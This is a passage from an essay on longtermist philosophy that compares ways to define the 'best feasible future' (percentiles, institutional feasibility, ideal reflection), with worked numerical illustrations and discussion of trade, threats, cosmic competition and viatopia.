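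A low score therefore requires a future that even the observer could not foresee. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman believe that important features of the long-run future are still undetermined and could become determined fairly soon. But they allow that most people might reach similar ideas about what is good to do if they thought about it for long enough, and they don't claim that the future is necessarily very contingent from where we stand today. A benchmark at the 99.99th percentile requires something closer to that stronger claim.

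The benchmark also depends on the date of the forecast. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use *lock-in* to mean that much of the uncertainty about some important feature of the future disappears, leaving far fewer realistic possibilities. Under the tyranny from which humanity has a 1% chance of escape, escape is a hundred times likelier than the one-in-10,000 cutoff, so the benchmark would still be a future in which people escape. If the chance of escape fell below one in 10,000, the 99.99th percentile would be some future under the regime, and life under the tyranny could score close to 1. To count the takeover as a loss, we have to use the distribution from before it happened.

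### Why not use the best possible future?

If 1 on the scale is the very best future that could happen, scores can depend on extraordinarily unlikely futures, because nobody can rule out that some of these are better than anything we have considered. Suppose people a century from now judge that their world is 50% as good as the best it could have been. They then learn that there had been a 10^−1,000,000 chance of a future five times better than that supposed best. Their world's score drops to 10%, even though the discovery makes no practical difference to the expected value of the future as it looked beforehand and gives nobody a reason to have acted differently.

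With a percentile, this doesn't happen. A chance of 10^−1,000,000 is far too small to shift the 99.99th percentile, so the score stays at 50%. A percentile also exists when a maximum doesn't. The Pasadena game has no largest prize, but it does have a 99.99th percentile, at about 630. (That doesn't give it a score, since its expected value is undefined.)

Defining the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile ignores the top 0.01%, which might contain most of what matters. OscarD, commenting on the summary by MacAskill and finm, asked whether anything important happens there. He had been assuming that the 99.99th percentile was about as good as the best future, so that scores would not go far above 1, but realised this wasn't obvious. MacAskill's reply addressed a different question, which was what distribution OscarD's graph should show.

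The assumption can fail badly. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the future has a 0.005% chance of being worth a million units and is otherwise worth 1 unit. Its expected value is about 51 units. The "best feasible" future, defined as the 99.99th percentile, is worth only 1 unit, because the million-unit future has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. The expected value is therefore about 5,100% of the "best feasible" value, but only about 0.005% of the maximum.

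On linear views, a well-run cosmos is about 10²² times better than common-sense utopia, so gaps like this arise easily. Someone who holds a linear view and thinks the chance of settling the cosmos is just under one in 10,000 can't sensibly use this benchmark.

A compromise is to average the upper tail. The benchmark would be the expected value of the future given that it falls in, say, the best 0.1% of outcomes:

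f* = E[V | V is in the top 0.1%]

Each future in the tail now affects the benchmark in proportion to its probability. The 10^−1,000,000 chance again has no noticeable effect, while a 0.005% chance of something magnificent has a large one. The expected score can't exceed 100%, because the average over all futures can't exceed the average over the best 0.1%. If no future is worse than extinction, the expected score can't fall below 0.1% either, because the top 0.1% of futures alone contribute a thousandth of their own average to the overall average. In the invented case above, averaging the top 0.1% gives a benchmark of about 50,000 units and a score of 0.1%.

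The average value of the futures above a percentile is probably a better benchmark than the percentile alone for anyone who believes that most of the expected value lies in very unlikely futures. But it is harder to estimate, because we need to know what the future at the percentile would be like and also how much better the futures above it are. On a linear view, that brings back all the questions about physical limits that the percentile let us avoid.

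Defining the best feasible future by a percentile requires choosing a cutoff, and I can't think of an argument for choosing 99.99% over 99.9%. Moorhouse and MacAskill use 99.99% in their definition, but their worked example of a future whose value depends on several qualities at once labels the 99.9th percentile "best feasible".

### Five qualities multiplied together

That example is the five-quality model from the discussion of fat tails, with each quality drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill use it to explain how one flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. They compare such a future to the life of someone who has good relationships, money and interesting work but also severe depression or chronic pain, and whose wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of the most fortunate. In their numerical example, six qualities score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03,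 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.02.

The model is simple enough to calculate the effect of each benchmark exactly. With independent qualities that average ½, the expected value of the future is (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.031. For the percentiles we need the chance that the product exceeds some value x. The negative logarithm of a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 follows an exponential distribution, and adding five of these gives a gamma distribution. With t = −ln x, the result is

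P(V > x) = 1 − x(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24)

At x = 0.5, for example, t is 0.693 and the bracket is 1.9985, so the chance of a future worth more than half the maximum is 1 − 0.99925, or about 0.08%. We find the 99.99th percentile by setting the left-hand side to 0.0001 and solving for x numerically, which gives 0.64. We then divide 1/32 by this benchmark to get the expected score, and put half the benchmark into the formula to get the chance of a mostly-great future.

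| Benchmark (illustration) | Its value | Expected score | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Average of the top 0.1% | 0.55 | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| Average of the top 0.01% | 0.69 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Maximum | 1 | 3.1% | 0.08% |

The expected score roughly halves between the first row and the last, but the chance of a mostly-great future falls by a factor of about 20. Futures become rare very quickly towards the top of this distribution, so raising the threshold from 0.24 to 0.5 excludes nearly all that had cleared it. Estimates of how many futures are mostly great therefore require a much more carefully chosen benchmark than estimates of the average.

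The number of qualities matters even more. In the comments on the summary by MacAskill and finm, Carl Shulman pointed out that if value depends on many factors, we will still get many of them wrong after any improvement. MacAskill replied that this is true of a hundred factors but perhaps not of five. Extending the calculation supports both points.

| Qualities (illustration) | 99.99th percentile | Expected score against it | Expected score against the maximum |
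|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.16% | 0.0001% |

With five qualities, a future at the 99.99th percentile does very well on all of them, with a typical (geometric average) value of 0.91. With 20 qualities, the typical value is only 0.69, and the product is less than a thousandth of what a perfect society would achieve. That future is still the best feasible one by definition, so a civilisation that matched it would score 1 and count as a eutopia.

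The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. Moorhouse notes in the same discussion that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving the average of any single factor. At the extreme, all five qualities could rise and fall together, perhaps because they all depend on how wisely people make decisions. The value of the future is then U⁵, where U is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the average value is 1/6. The 99.99th percentile is almost exactly 1, so the expected score is 17% and the chance of a mostly-great future is 13%, compared with 4.9% and 0.6% before. Nobody has measured how closely happiness, freedom and diversity would go together in an advanced civilisation, and it can't be derived from the model.

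### Futures in which people aim for the best

The five-quality model does not include people who try to get all five qualities right. Moorhouse and MacAskill's test for fussy moral views likewise excludes futures in which people make this kind of extra effort. MacAskill replied to OscarD that a graph of fussiness should use the distribution that excludes those futures. The benchmark comes from the unrestricted distribution, which includes them.

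The distinction matters because a small chance of success is enough to set the benchmark. Suppose that in 5% of futures people deliberately pursue the best outcome and achieve almost all of the maximum, and that the other 95% follow the independent five-quality model. Five per cent is far more than one in 10,000, so the benchmark is about 1. The deliberate effort raises the chance of a mostly-great future from 0.08% to just over 5%, and the expected score is 0.05 + 0.95/32, or about 8%.

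A narrow target can be fairly likely to be hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of powered flight, which is common because engineers aimed at it, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies. How likely people are to aim at the best future, and to agree on what it is, depends on their motives and institutions. When a percentile defines the best feasible future, these likelihoods affect the benchmark as well as the average.

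### When better prospects lower the score

Because the benchmark depends on probabilities, good news about the future can reduce its score. Consider an illustration in which the future is worth 1,000, 100, 10 or 0 units. The first three have probabilities of 0.005%, 1% and 79%, and the remaining 19.995% goes to the worthless outcome. The expected value is

0.00005 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 100 + 0.79 × 10 = 0.05 + 1 + 7.9 = 8.95

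The best outcome is too rare to reach the 99.99th percentile, so the benchmark is 100 and the expected score is about 9%.

If the chance of the best outcome rises to 0.02%, with the extra 0.015% taken from the worthless one, the prospects improve according to any view that ranks the four outcomes in this order. The expected value rises to 9.10. But the best outcome is now more likely than one in 10,000, so the benchmark rises to 1,000 and the score falls to 0.9%. The chance of a mostly-great future also falls, from 1% to 0.02%, because a future worth 100 no longer qualifies.

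The other benchmarks work better in this case. The score rises slightly when measured against the maximum, from 0.895% to 0.910%, as it should. It wrongly falls when measured against the average of the top 0.1%, from 6.2% to 3.3%, but this drop is much smaller.

The same arithmetic applies when people disagree about the future. In the table, the second and third forecasters use the two distributions above. The first thinks a future worth 100 is less likely than they do.

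| Forecaster (illustration) | Chance of 1,000 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 10 | Expected value | Benchmark | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 0.005% | 0.004% | 79% | 7.95 | 10 | 80% |
| Moderate | 0.005% | 1% | 79% | 8.95 | 100 | 9% |
| Hopeful | 0.02% | 1% | 79% | 9.10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The gloomy forecaster reports by far the highest score. She thinks anything better than 10 is almost impossible, so by her standard humanity is on course to get most of what it can. Her pessimism about the best futures lowers the standard against which the expected future is judged. The hopeful forecaster expects slightly more value than either of the others but sounds the most pessimistic. MacAskill's claim that a surviving humanity will probably get less than 10% of what it could therefore partly reflects optimism about how good the best feasible futures are.

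A defender of the percentile can say that this is what a relative measure is for. If a future worth 1,000 becomes a realistic prospect, then humanity is falling further short of what it could realistically have. Nobody should use the score to decide whether a change is an improvement, because expected value already measures that. When we compare two actions, we should use the same benchmark for both. With a benchmark of 100, the change above raises the score from 8.95% to 9.10%, and with a benchmark of 1,000 it raises it from 0.895% to 0.910%, a relative gain of 1.7% in both cases. This is a good reply when the aim is to choose between actions, but it doesn't help a reader compare one author's 80% with another's 9%.

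For that comparison, the defender can appeal to the well-informed observer. There is one correct distribution, so at most one of the three forecasters is right about the benchmark. The gloomy forecaster's pessimism leads her to misjudge the benchmark but doesn't change it. This is the main advantage of pseudo-objective probabilities over personal ones. But every published score is still someone's estimate of what the observer would say, and that estimate can depend on how the person handles uncertainty.

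Suppose an author thinks the moderate and hopeful distributions are equally likely to be the observer's. Averaging the two scores gives 4.9%. Dividing the average expected value by the average benchmark gives 9.025/550, or 1.6%. Merging the two distributions first gives the best outcome a probability of 0.0125%, which is enough to put the benchmark at 1,000 and the score at 0.9%. The definition of a best feasible future doesn't determine which of these three scores to report.

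One could also fairly object that the example is rigged, since it has only four outcomes with tenfold gaps between them. In the five-quality model, the distribution is smooth, and a small change in the probabilities moves the benchmark only a little. How reassuring this is depends on the moral view. On a bounded view with a low ceiling, most good futures have values close to the ceiling, so the benchmark has little room to jump. On a linear view, the number of settled galaxies could easily cluster around a few widely separated values. A civilisation might stay around one star, fill its own galaxy, or learn to cross between galaxies and settle nearly everything within reach. If the chance of the last outcome is close to one in 10,000, a slight change in that estimate could move the benchmark by a factor of billions.

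Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves object to a similar effect when they discuss how to average over uncertain moral views. One method puts every view on the same scale, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They reject it because the value of the best feasible future depends on facts about the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, any benefit of a known size, such as saving a million lives, would then have shrunk more than a billionfold as a fraction of the best future. The method would therefore have cut the linear view's weight in decisions about such benefits to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd.

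## What institutions and motives allow

The percentile definition counts a future as feasible if it is likely enough. Political philosophers more often ask whether people could reach it from where they are now, with the technology, institutions and motives they have or could acquire. On that approach, the benchmark is the best future that some society could plausibly achieve. A perfectly run cosmos might not qualify, even if the stars contain enough energy to support one.

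### The feasibility frontier

Economists call the limit on what an economy can make with its labour, capital and raw materials its "production possibility frontier". The philosopher David Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, extends the idea to whole societies. He counts institutional capacity and people's capacity for motivation as resources, alongside money and technology. People can convert some of these resources into others, for example by using institutions to cultivate public spirit, or invest them, for example by using political will to pass reforms that will make cooperation easier later. But resources used for one goal are no longer available for another.

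Wiens describes the world at any moment by its stock of resources, the ways of converting one resource into another, the causal processes that turn resources into social outcomes, and the outcomes themselves. A state of affairs is feasible only if it occurs in at least one possible history that matches ours in all these respects today. The *feasibility frontier* is the outer limit of what meets this condition.

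A society has to meet all the constraints at once. Suppose a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 units of motivation and $15 million. A society might be able to raise any one of these but not all three, because raising the money would use up the motivation.

The test does not depend on probability. If some available policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a wonderful future, that future is inside the frontier, even though it may be well above the 99.99th percentile. The economist Tyler Cowen (2004) argues instead that feasibility is a matter of degree, in which case the frontier would have no sharp boundary.

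Motives make an option infeasible only when people are incapable of choosing it, not when they could choose it but don't. For example, if no mixture of norms and incentives could get everyone on Earth to give away half their income by tomorrow, then that outcome is infeasible for tomorrow. It might still be feasible within a century if people could change the norms by then.

Wiens, writing about political reform, doubts that anyone can locate the feasibility frontier with confidence beyond the medium term, because there are too many variables and the effects of early changes compound. A benchmark for settling galaxies would require the same judgement over billions of years, so any number given for it is a stipulation, though we can still work out what it would depend on.

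### Dividing up the cosmos

Suppose that value is linear in resources. People who aim at the best use of resources control a share s of the cosmos and use it perfectly. Everyone else's resources produce a fraction e of the best possible value per unit. The future is then worth

V = s + (1 − s)e

With s = 0.1 and e = 0, the future scores 10% against a benchmark in which people who aim at the best control everything. If no plausible settlement would give them control of more than 40%, the best achievable future is worth 0.4, and the same future scores 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

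The table varies e while keeping s at 0.1, and assumes that e would be the same in the benchmark settlement.

| Efficiency of everyone else, e (illustration) | Score against full control | Score against a 40% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 97% |

Raising e from 0 to 0.25 does as much good as more than tripling the share held by people who aim at the best. The choice of benchmark also matters less as e rises, because it makes less difference who is in control.

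The last column changes if the best plausible settlement would also have included more trade. Suppose that settlement combined a 40% share with e = 0.5, for a value of 0.7. A future with s = 0.1 and e = 0 then scores 14% instead of 25%. Anyone who uses an institutional benchmark therefore has to decide whether the absence of trade is a constraint on what was feasible or a failure to achieve it.

### Will people agree on what is best?

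The share s would be close to 1 if most people with power came to agree on what makes the future good and wanted to bring it about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". These people would have to want to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be surprising. Someone who would keep helping the poor even after learning that something else was better doesn't have this motivation.

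If this kind of convergence were likely, even a global dictatorship might turn out well, since the dictator would eventually discover what is good and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't believe this, but they report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts did.

People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for an undifferentiated bliss that contains hardly any desires, which the second would consider a disaster. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their agreement now is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it.

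Moral progress may be weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the forces behind it may not last. Groups that suffered discrimination won rights partly by protesting and organising, which the 200 million chickens slaughtered each day cannot do. People might design digital minds that never complain, even about treatment that is bad for them.

Advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. This would probably remove many factual and logical errors. But people would also have to want to act on the results. If you suspected that after so much thought you would no longer see any reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would reject or ignore the advice of their more reflective selves.

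Great wealth might increase the share of resources that people devote to altruism, because they run out of selfish things to buy sooner than ways to do good. Someone a million times richer than today's rich, with even a weak wish to do good, might spend nearly everything on it. But some selfish desires, such as a wish to collect galaxies, have no natural limit. Billionaires' current giving also provides little support for the theory. At a 5% return, their $16 trillion of wealth yields about $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that return. If people devoted only 6% of the cosmos to altruism, s could not exceed 0.06.

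Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence is a dilemma. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, they may be so strange that people who learn them feel no desire to act on them. If there are no such truths, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach the same moral views. To converge, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Shared human nature is too weak to settle such precise questions, so Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs.

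This argument is only as strong as the case for a narrow target. If the two utilitarians choose different experiences, each 60% as good by the other's standards, then e is 0.6 and the future is mostly great whoever gets the resources. Exact agreement is needed only if small differences in what people create make enormous differences in value. MacAskill, writing with Assadi, is agnostic about the most extreme version of that claim.

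Even if nobody is trying to do what is best overall, e need not be zero. People who pursue their own happiness may create a lot of it, and almost any long-term project requires knowledge, which may be good in itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this could make the future very good in absolute terms. They doubt that it would make the future mostly great, because people produce less of something when they want it only as a means. For example, someone who reads in order to be well informed will end up with fewer books than someone whose goal is to own as many as possible.

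### Trade between moral views

A small group may be able to get much of what it wants by trading. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such compromises are the most likely route to a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify as one.

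Trade can raise either term in the formula. It raises s when groups exchange resources they value differently. For instance, people who want benefits soon could trade distant galaxies for goods they can enjoy now. It raises e when groups agree to change how they use what they have. If one group cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they could create a shared society of people who are both blissful and wise, and neither group would lose much. AI might make such deals easier to find and enforce.

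Trade is hardest between groups whose views are all linear. Each wants as many galaxies as possible, and what is best for one is probably close to worthless for the others. Similar views can make trade even harder. Two groups that both value worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer a group of environmentalists.

A lot therefore depends on how many linear views there are. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 in N people are altruistic, altruists make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. Suppose N is 100, everyone else's wishes take almost none of the cosmos's resources to satisfy, and the people with linear preferences divide the rest equally. The altruists, 1% of the population, then get 10% of the cosmos. But they also have to agree with each other. If they split into five equal camps that see no value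 in each other's projects, s for the camp that is right is only 0.02.

The timing of the bargain matters too. People who are still fairly poor by future standards might trade their claim to distant galaxies for a long and comfortable life. Once they have that life, any further desires may be linear in resources and take far more to satisfy.

Trade also depends on people with the right views having some power to begin with. Suppose that 1% of people hold the correct view, that trade would turn their 1% of power into 10% of the resources, and that e is 0. If power is evenly spread, the future is worth 0.1. If one person chosen at random rules everything and never trades, the future has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing, for an average of 0.01. The dictatorship is ten times worse on average, although only the dictatorship has any chance of a mostly-great future.

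### Threats

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob loses whether or not he gives in. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their share even if nobody carries out a threat.

The formula can include threats that people do carry out. Let h be the share of resources that others spend on carrying them out, and let each unit spent this way do k times as much harm as the best use would do good:

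V = s + (1 − s − h)e − kh

As an illustration, suppose s = 0.1, e = 0.25 and h = 0.01. If k is 1, the future is worth 0.31, slightly less than the 0.33 it would be worth without threats. If k is 30, the future is worth 0.02, and if k is above about 32, it is worse than extinction. Putting one per cent of the cosmos to the worst uses can therefore cancel the value of everything else, if those uses are much worse than the best uses are good.

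Threats are even more damaging on bounded views that aggregate good and bad separately, where one bad star system can cancel out the good of a whole cosmos. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if people carry out even a modest number of threats, compromise is likely to produce a mostly-great future only on views that cap total value, subtract bad from good before applying the cap, and don't give bad things much extra weight. If people can prevent such threats, compromise falls short of a mostly-great future only on linear views.

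The treatment of threats is probably the least secure part of their case. They say that they haven't studied threats in depth and that little public writing on them exists, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. They don't find it obvious that a legal system able to prevent threats would be stable, or that every group would agree to it.

The body of the essay compares these routes in words, without giving each one a probability. MacAskill does give an overall estimate of the future's expected value if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1% of what it could be. He raised it to nearly 10% after hearing some of these arguments, then lowered it to 5–10% after analysing them further.

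An institutional benchmark of 0.4 would raise that figure to 12.5–25% if all the expected value comes from compromises that give people who aim at the best a modest share. If the expected value comes from a small chance of complete convergence, the figure stays at 5–10%, because the same limit also caps the value that convergence could achieve.

### Competition

All of this assumes that people can decide how to use their share of the cosmos. Competition might not leave them that choice.

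Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models settlers who send probes, or "seeds", from star to star. Nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, so each star belongs to whoever arrives first. The settlers have varied goals, and some are willing to sacrifice more than others for speed. After enough generations, the settlers at the front are the descendants of those who travelled fastest, whatever the first settlers wanted.

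The model shows how far this goes. Let N be the number of seeds launched from a star and A the number that have to be launched for one to survive the journey. Each settled star then leads to N/A new settlements. If this number is above 1 at the front, some settlers can launch sooner or travel further, accept that fewer seeds will survive, and still pull ahead. The only stable front is therefore one where

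N/A = 1

In the model, only one seed from each star survives, on average, to settle another. Settlers put everything they don't need to replace themselves into speed, which leaves nothing for good lives. The model also predicts large regions full of unused resources, though the paper's title suggests that settlers burn everything, because few settlers stay behind and those who do are in a hurry to catch up.

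Policing the settlement front would be difficult. In the mailing-list message *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) explains that the cost of catching settlers who have slipped ahead rises roughly exponentially with their lead. His *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

One reply is that the selection in Hanson's model needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that his settlers make short hops, but settlers who travel directly to distant galaxies would go through few generations. Competition between them could still change their strategies.

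Patient settlers could also race as hard as everyone else and build good societies once there is nothing left to claim. Instructions to do this would take up little room on a probe. If they slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be only ten light years behind after travelling ten billion. In an endless universe, faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones, but accelerating expansion ends the race before then.

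This reply relies on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*, that people with good values can copy whatever strategies work for their rivals. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this assumption may be false. He imagines "locusts" that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. People who want to use the galaxy can't copy this strategy without destroying what they are competing for.

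Carlsmith distinguishes a race against locusts from an ordinary arms race, in which all sides would prefer to spend less and can benefit from an agreement. Locusts want the race itself, so they have no reason to sign one. Good people may have other disadvantages, such as refusing to lie, protecting fragile biological humans, or stopping to consider whether their plans are right.

The size of the loss is very uncertain. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%, because distances are so great that whoever reaches a galaxy first could guard it with a small fraction of its resources. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the value of the future. That would reduce a score of 10% to 8%, a much smaller change than varying s and e produces. But the same commenter gives around a 40% chance that agents in our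 universe could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would destroy everything it reached, however well defended.

Competition might also preserve some of what we value. Carlsmith notes that locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and that any sufficiently intelligent, self-aware agent may be conscious. In a December 2025 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks how human values might survive among many competing AIs. A commenter on the LessWrong version reads parts of it as suggesting that competition might favour friendship, play and even democracy above all else, and disagrees. If the suggestion is right, e could be well above zero without anyone aiming at the good. But the evidence comes from animals and human societies, and minds that can copy or merge with each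 other might compete very differently.

### Coordination and its price

Bostrom's answer to destructive competition is a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI system, or a set of rules that everyone has to follow. A singleton could prevent a wasteful race from starting, while no competitor was yet too far ahead to catch. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's work on lock-in suggests that advanced AI could keep a singleton stable for millions of years.

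But the same technology could preserve a bad arrangement for just as long. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require considerable limits on competition, at least from locusts. He warns that an authority strong enough to impose those limits could become totalitarian or prevent further learning and discovery. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that even a democratic majority might ban things it doesn't care about but a minority values enormously.

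A society has to meet Wiens's constraints together, which matters here because trade works best when many groups have power, while preventing a race may require concentrating it. Suppose, for illustration, that widely dispersed power gives 40% of the resources to people who aim at the best and that trade raises e to 0.25. The future would be worth 0.55 without a race, but a race wastes half of everything and leaves 0.275. A world authority prevents the race but allows those people only 20% of the resources and keeps e at 0.1, for a value of 0.28.

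Someone who considers the obstacles one at a time might set the benchmark at 0.55, because preventing the race and having extensive trade are each possible. If no society could do both, the right institutional benchmark is 0.28, and a future worth 0.1 scores 36% rather than 18%.

### Can't or won't?

A critic could object that an institutional benchmark does not count avoidable failures against a society. Suppose the powerful refuse to let people who aim at the best have more than 10% of the resources. If we treat their refusal as a fixed fact about human motives, the best achievable future with e = 0 is worth only 0.1. Their society then scores 100% because their selfishness has lowered the benchmark.

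The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith avoids this by asking whether someone could do something if they tried. Otherwise, people could escape their obligations by being unwilling to meet them. Wiens replies that a theory of feasibility shouldn't assume that feasibility is what limits our obligations. He also points out that a lack of motivation can be blameless. Decent people may fail to cooperate because the stakes are high and they can't be sure that others will do their part. He thinks international economic cooperation failed for this reason between the world wars. A race into space could happen for the same reason.

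Wiens excludes only what people are incapable of choosing, so the benchmark should not be lowered because rulers who could share power won't. That answers the objection in principle, but in practice it is very hard to tell "can't" from "won't", especially over long periods. A thoughtful observer in 1700 might have concluded that no plausible society would give up slavery. Many countries later abolished it under pressure from Britain, which that observer would have had little reason to expect.

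A physical benchmark has the opposite fault, because it lowers a society's score for not doing what no society could do. If 40% is the largest share that any settlement could give to the best uses, and e is 0, a civilisation that achieves it scores 0.4. That score falls short of "mostly great" and doesn't show that the civilisation could do no better.

A physical ideal can also be a bad guide to reform. Wiens cites the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, who showed that when a society can't meet one condition of an ideal, the best achievable outcome may require departing from the others too. A perfect civilisation might need no inspectors, because everyone in it is trustworthy. But if a civilisation got rid of its inspectors before its people became trustworthy, it would move closer to the ideal in one respect while making a ruinous race more likely.

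An author can avoid both faults by reporting two numbers. In the original example,

0.1/1 = (0.1/0.4) × (0.4/1) = 25% × 40%

The 25% measures how well the society used its opportunities, and the 40% how much institutions and motives would have allowed at best. The missing 60% is still a loss, even though nobody is to blame for it.

The 40% limit is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure. If it is 20%, the society has achieved half of what it could, and if it is 80%, an eighth. Its score against full control is 10% in either case, so the physical benchmark is safer for estimating how much value is missing. Judging a society's conduct requires the institutional benchmark, which over cosmic periods depends on an estimate that Wiens thinks nobody can make.

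Wiens would rather start with social failures, meaning situations worse than an alternative we already know is feasible. If we knew that a treaty against extortion would hold, we could call its absence a failure without knowing what the best possible society looks like. But we still could not say what percentage of the achievable value had been lost.

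## What ideal reflection would endorse

Even if we knew every future that physics and institutions allow, and how likely each one is, we couldn't pick out the best without deciding what makes a future good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in Forethought's essay that, from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems might be a moral catastrophe. On those views, the best outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as a nature preserve forever. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock would say that preserve wastes nearly all the value the future could capture.

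Most longtermist writers want disputes like this to be settled by the correct moral view rather than by their own current opinions. For readers who doubt that there is a correct moral view, MacAskill rephrases this standard as "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process".

Moral realists, who believe in objective facts about value, and antirealists, who don't, disagree about whether ideal reflection could be wrong. The philosopher David Enoch explains why with an analogy, which a reader quotes in a comment on Gwern's post *Against utilitarianism*. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a failing watch might show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, we wouldn't have that reason to look after the battery. Realists see reflection as like an ordinary watch, so even ideal reflection might get the best future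 wrong. Antirealists think it can't, because the result of ideal reflection determines which future is best, but they then need some other reason to prefer ideal reflection to the values people already have.

### Extrapolation, the long reflection and viatopia

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal we should give a machine far more capable than we are. His answer was, roughly, what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. This volition is "extrapolated" because it goes beyond people's actual wishes, and "coherent" because the machine acts on it only where the extrapolated wishes agree. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about the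 best pizza toppings.

That restriction makes sense for a machine, which can leave the details to the people affected, but a benchmark needs a more complete ranking. If half of humanity would end up believing that value is linear and the other half that it has a low ceiling, they could all agree that extinction is worse than common-sense utopia, but they would still disagree about whether that utopia achieves almost all or almost none of the value possible.

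In Ord's long reflection, real people do the reflecting, so nobody has to predict what improved versions of them would want. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, describes the long reflection as a stable state of the world in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the good life and the most flourishing society would be. But the participants have ordinary human limitations, at least at first, so their conclusions could differ from those of an ideal process.

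MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of *viatopia*, which he defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The name means "by way of this place". He compares us to people lost in the wilderness who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which designs an ideal society and aims for it, and with what the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. He rejects utopianism because past utopias often look dystopian to us, and ours would probably look abhorrent to our descendants. He thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, it doesn't settle whether to accelerate AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser first.

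The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures open and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time.

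In 2025 he had described viatopia as a state in which society *can* guide itself to near-best outcomes. Being on track for them is a stronger condition, since a society might be able to reach a near-best future but be unlikely to. Both definitions require a standard for what counts as near-best, so viatopia postpones the choice of standard.

Postponing the question of what ideal reflection would endorse works well if the same intermediate state is a good starting point for most of the futures that might turn out to be best. Avoiding war is plausibly part of such a state, but keeping every option open is a less plausible part, because someone who fears suffering on a cosmic scale may want to rule out space settlement permanently.

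### Different procedures, different answers

Ideal reflection can provide a single standard only if it has a single result. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that it does. He had been attracted to the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, an idealised version of you would value it, but came to think that this view can't provide the authoritative standard that many people want from it.

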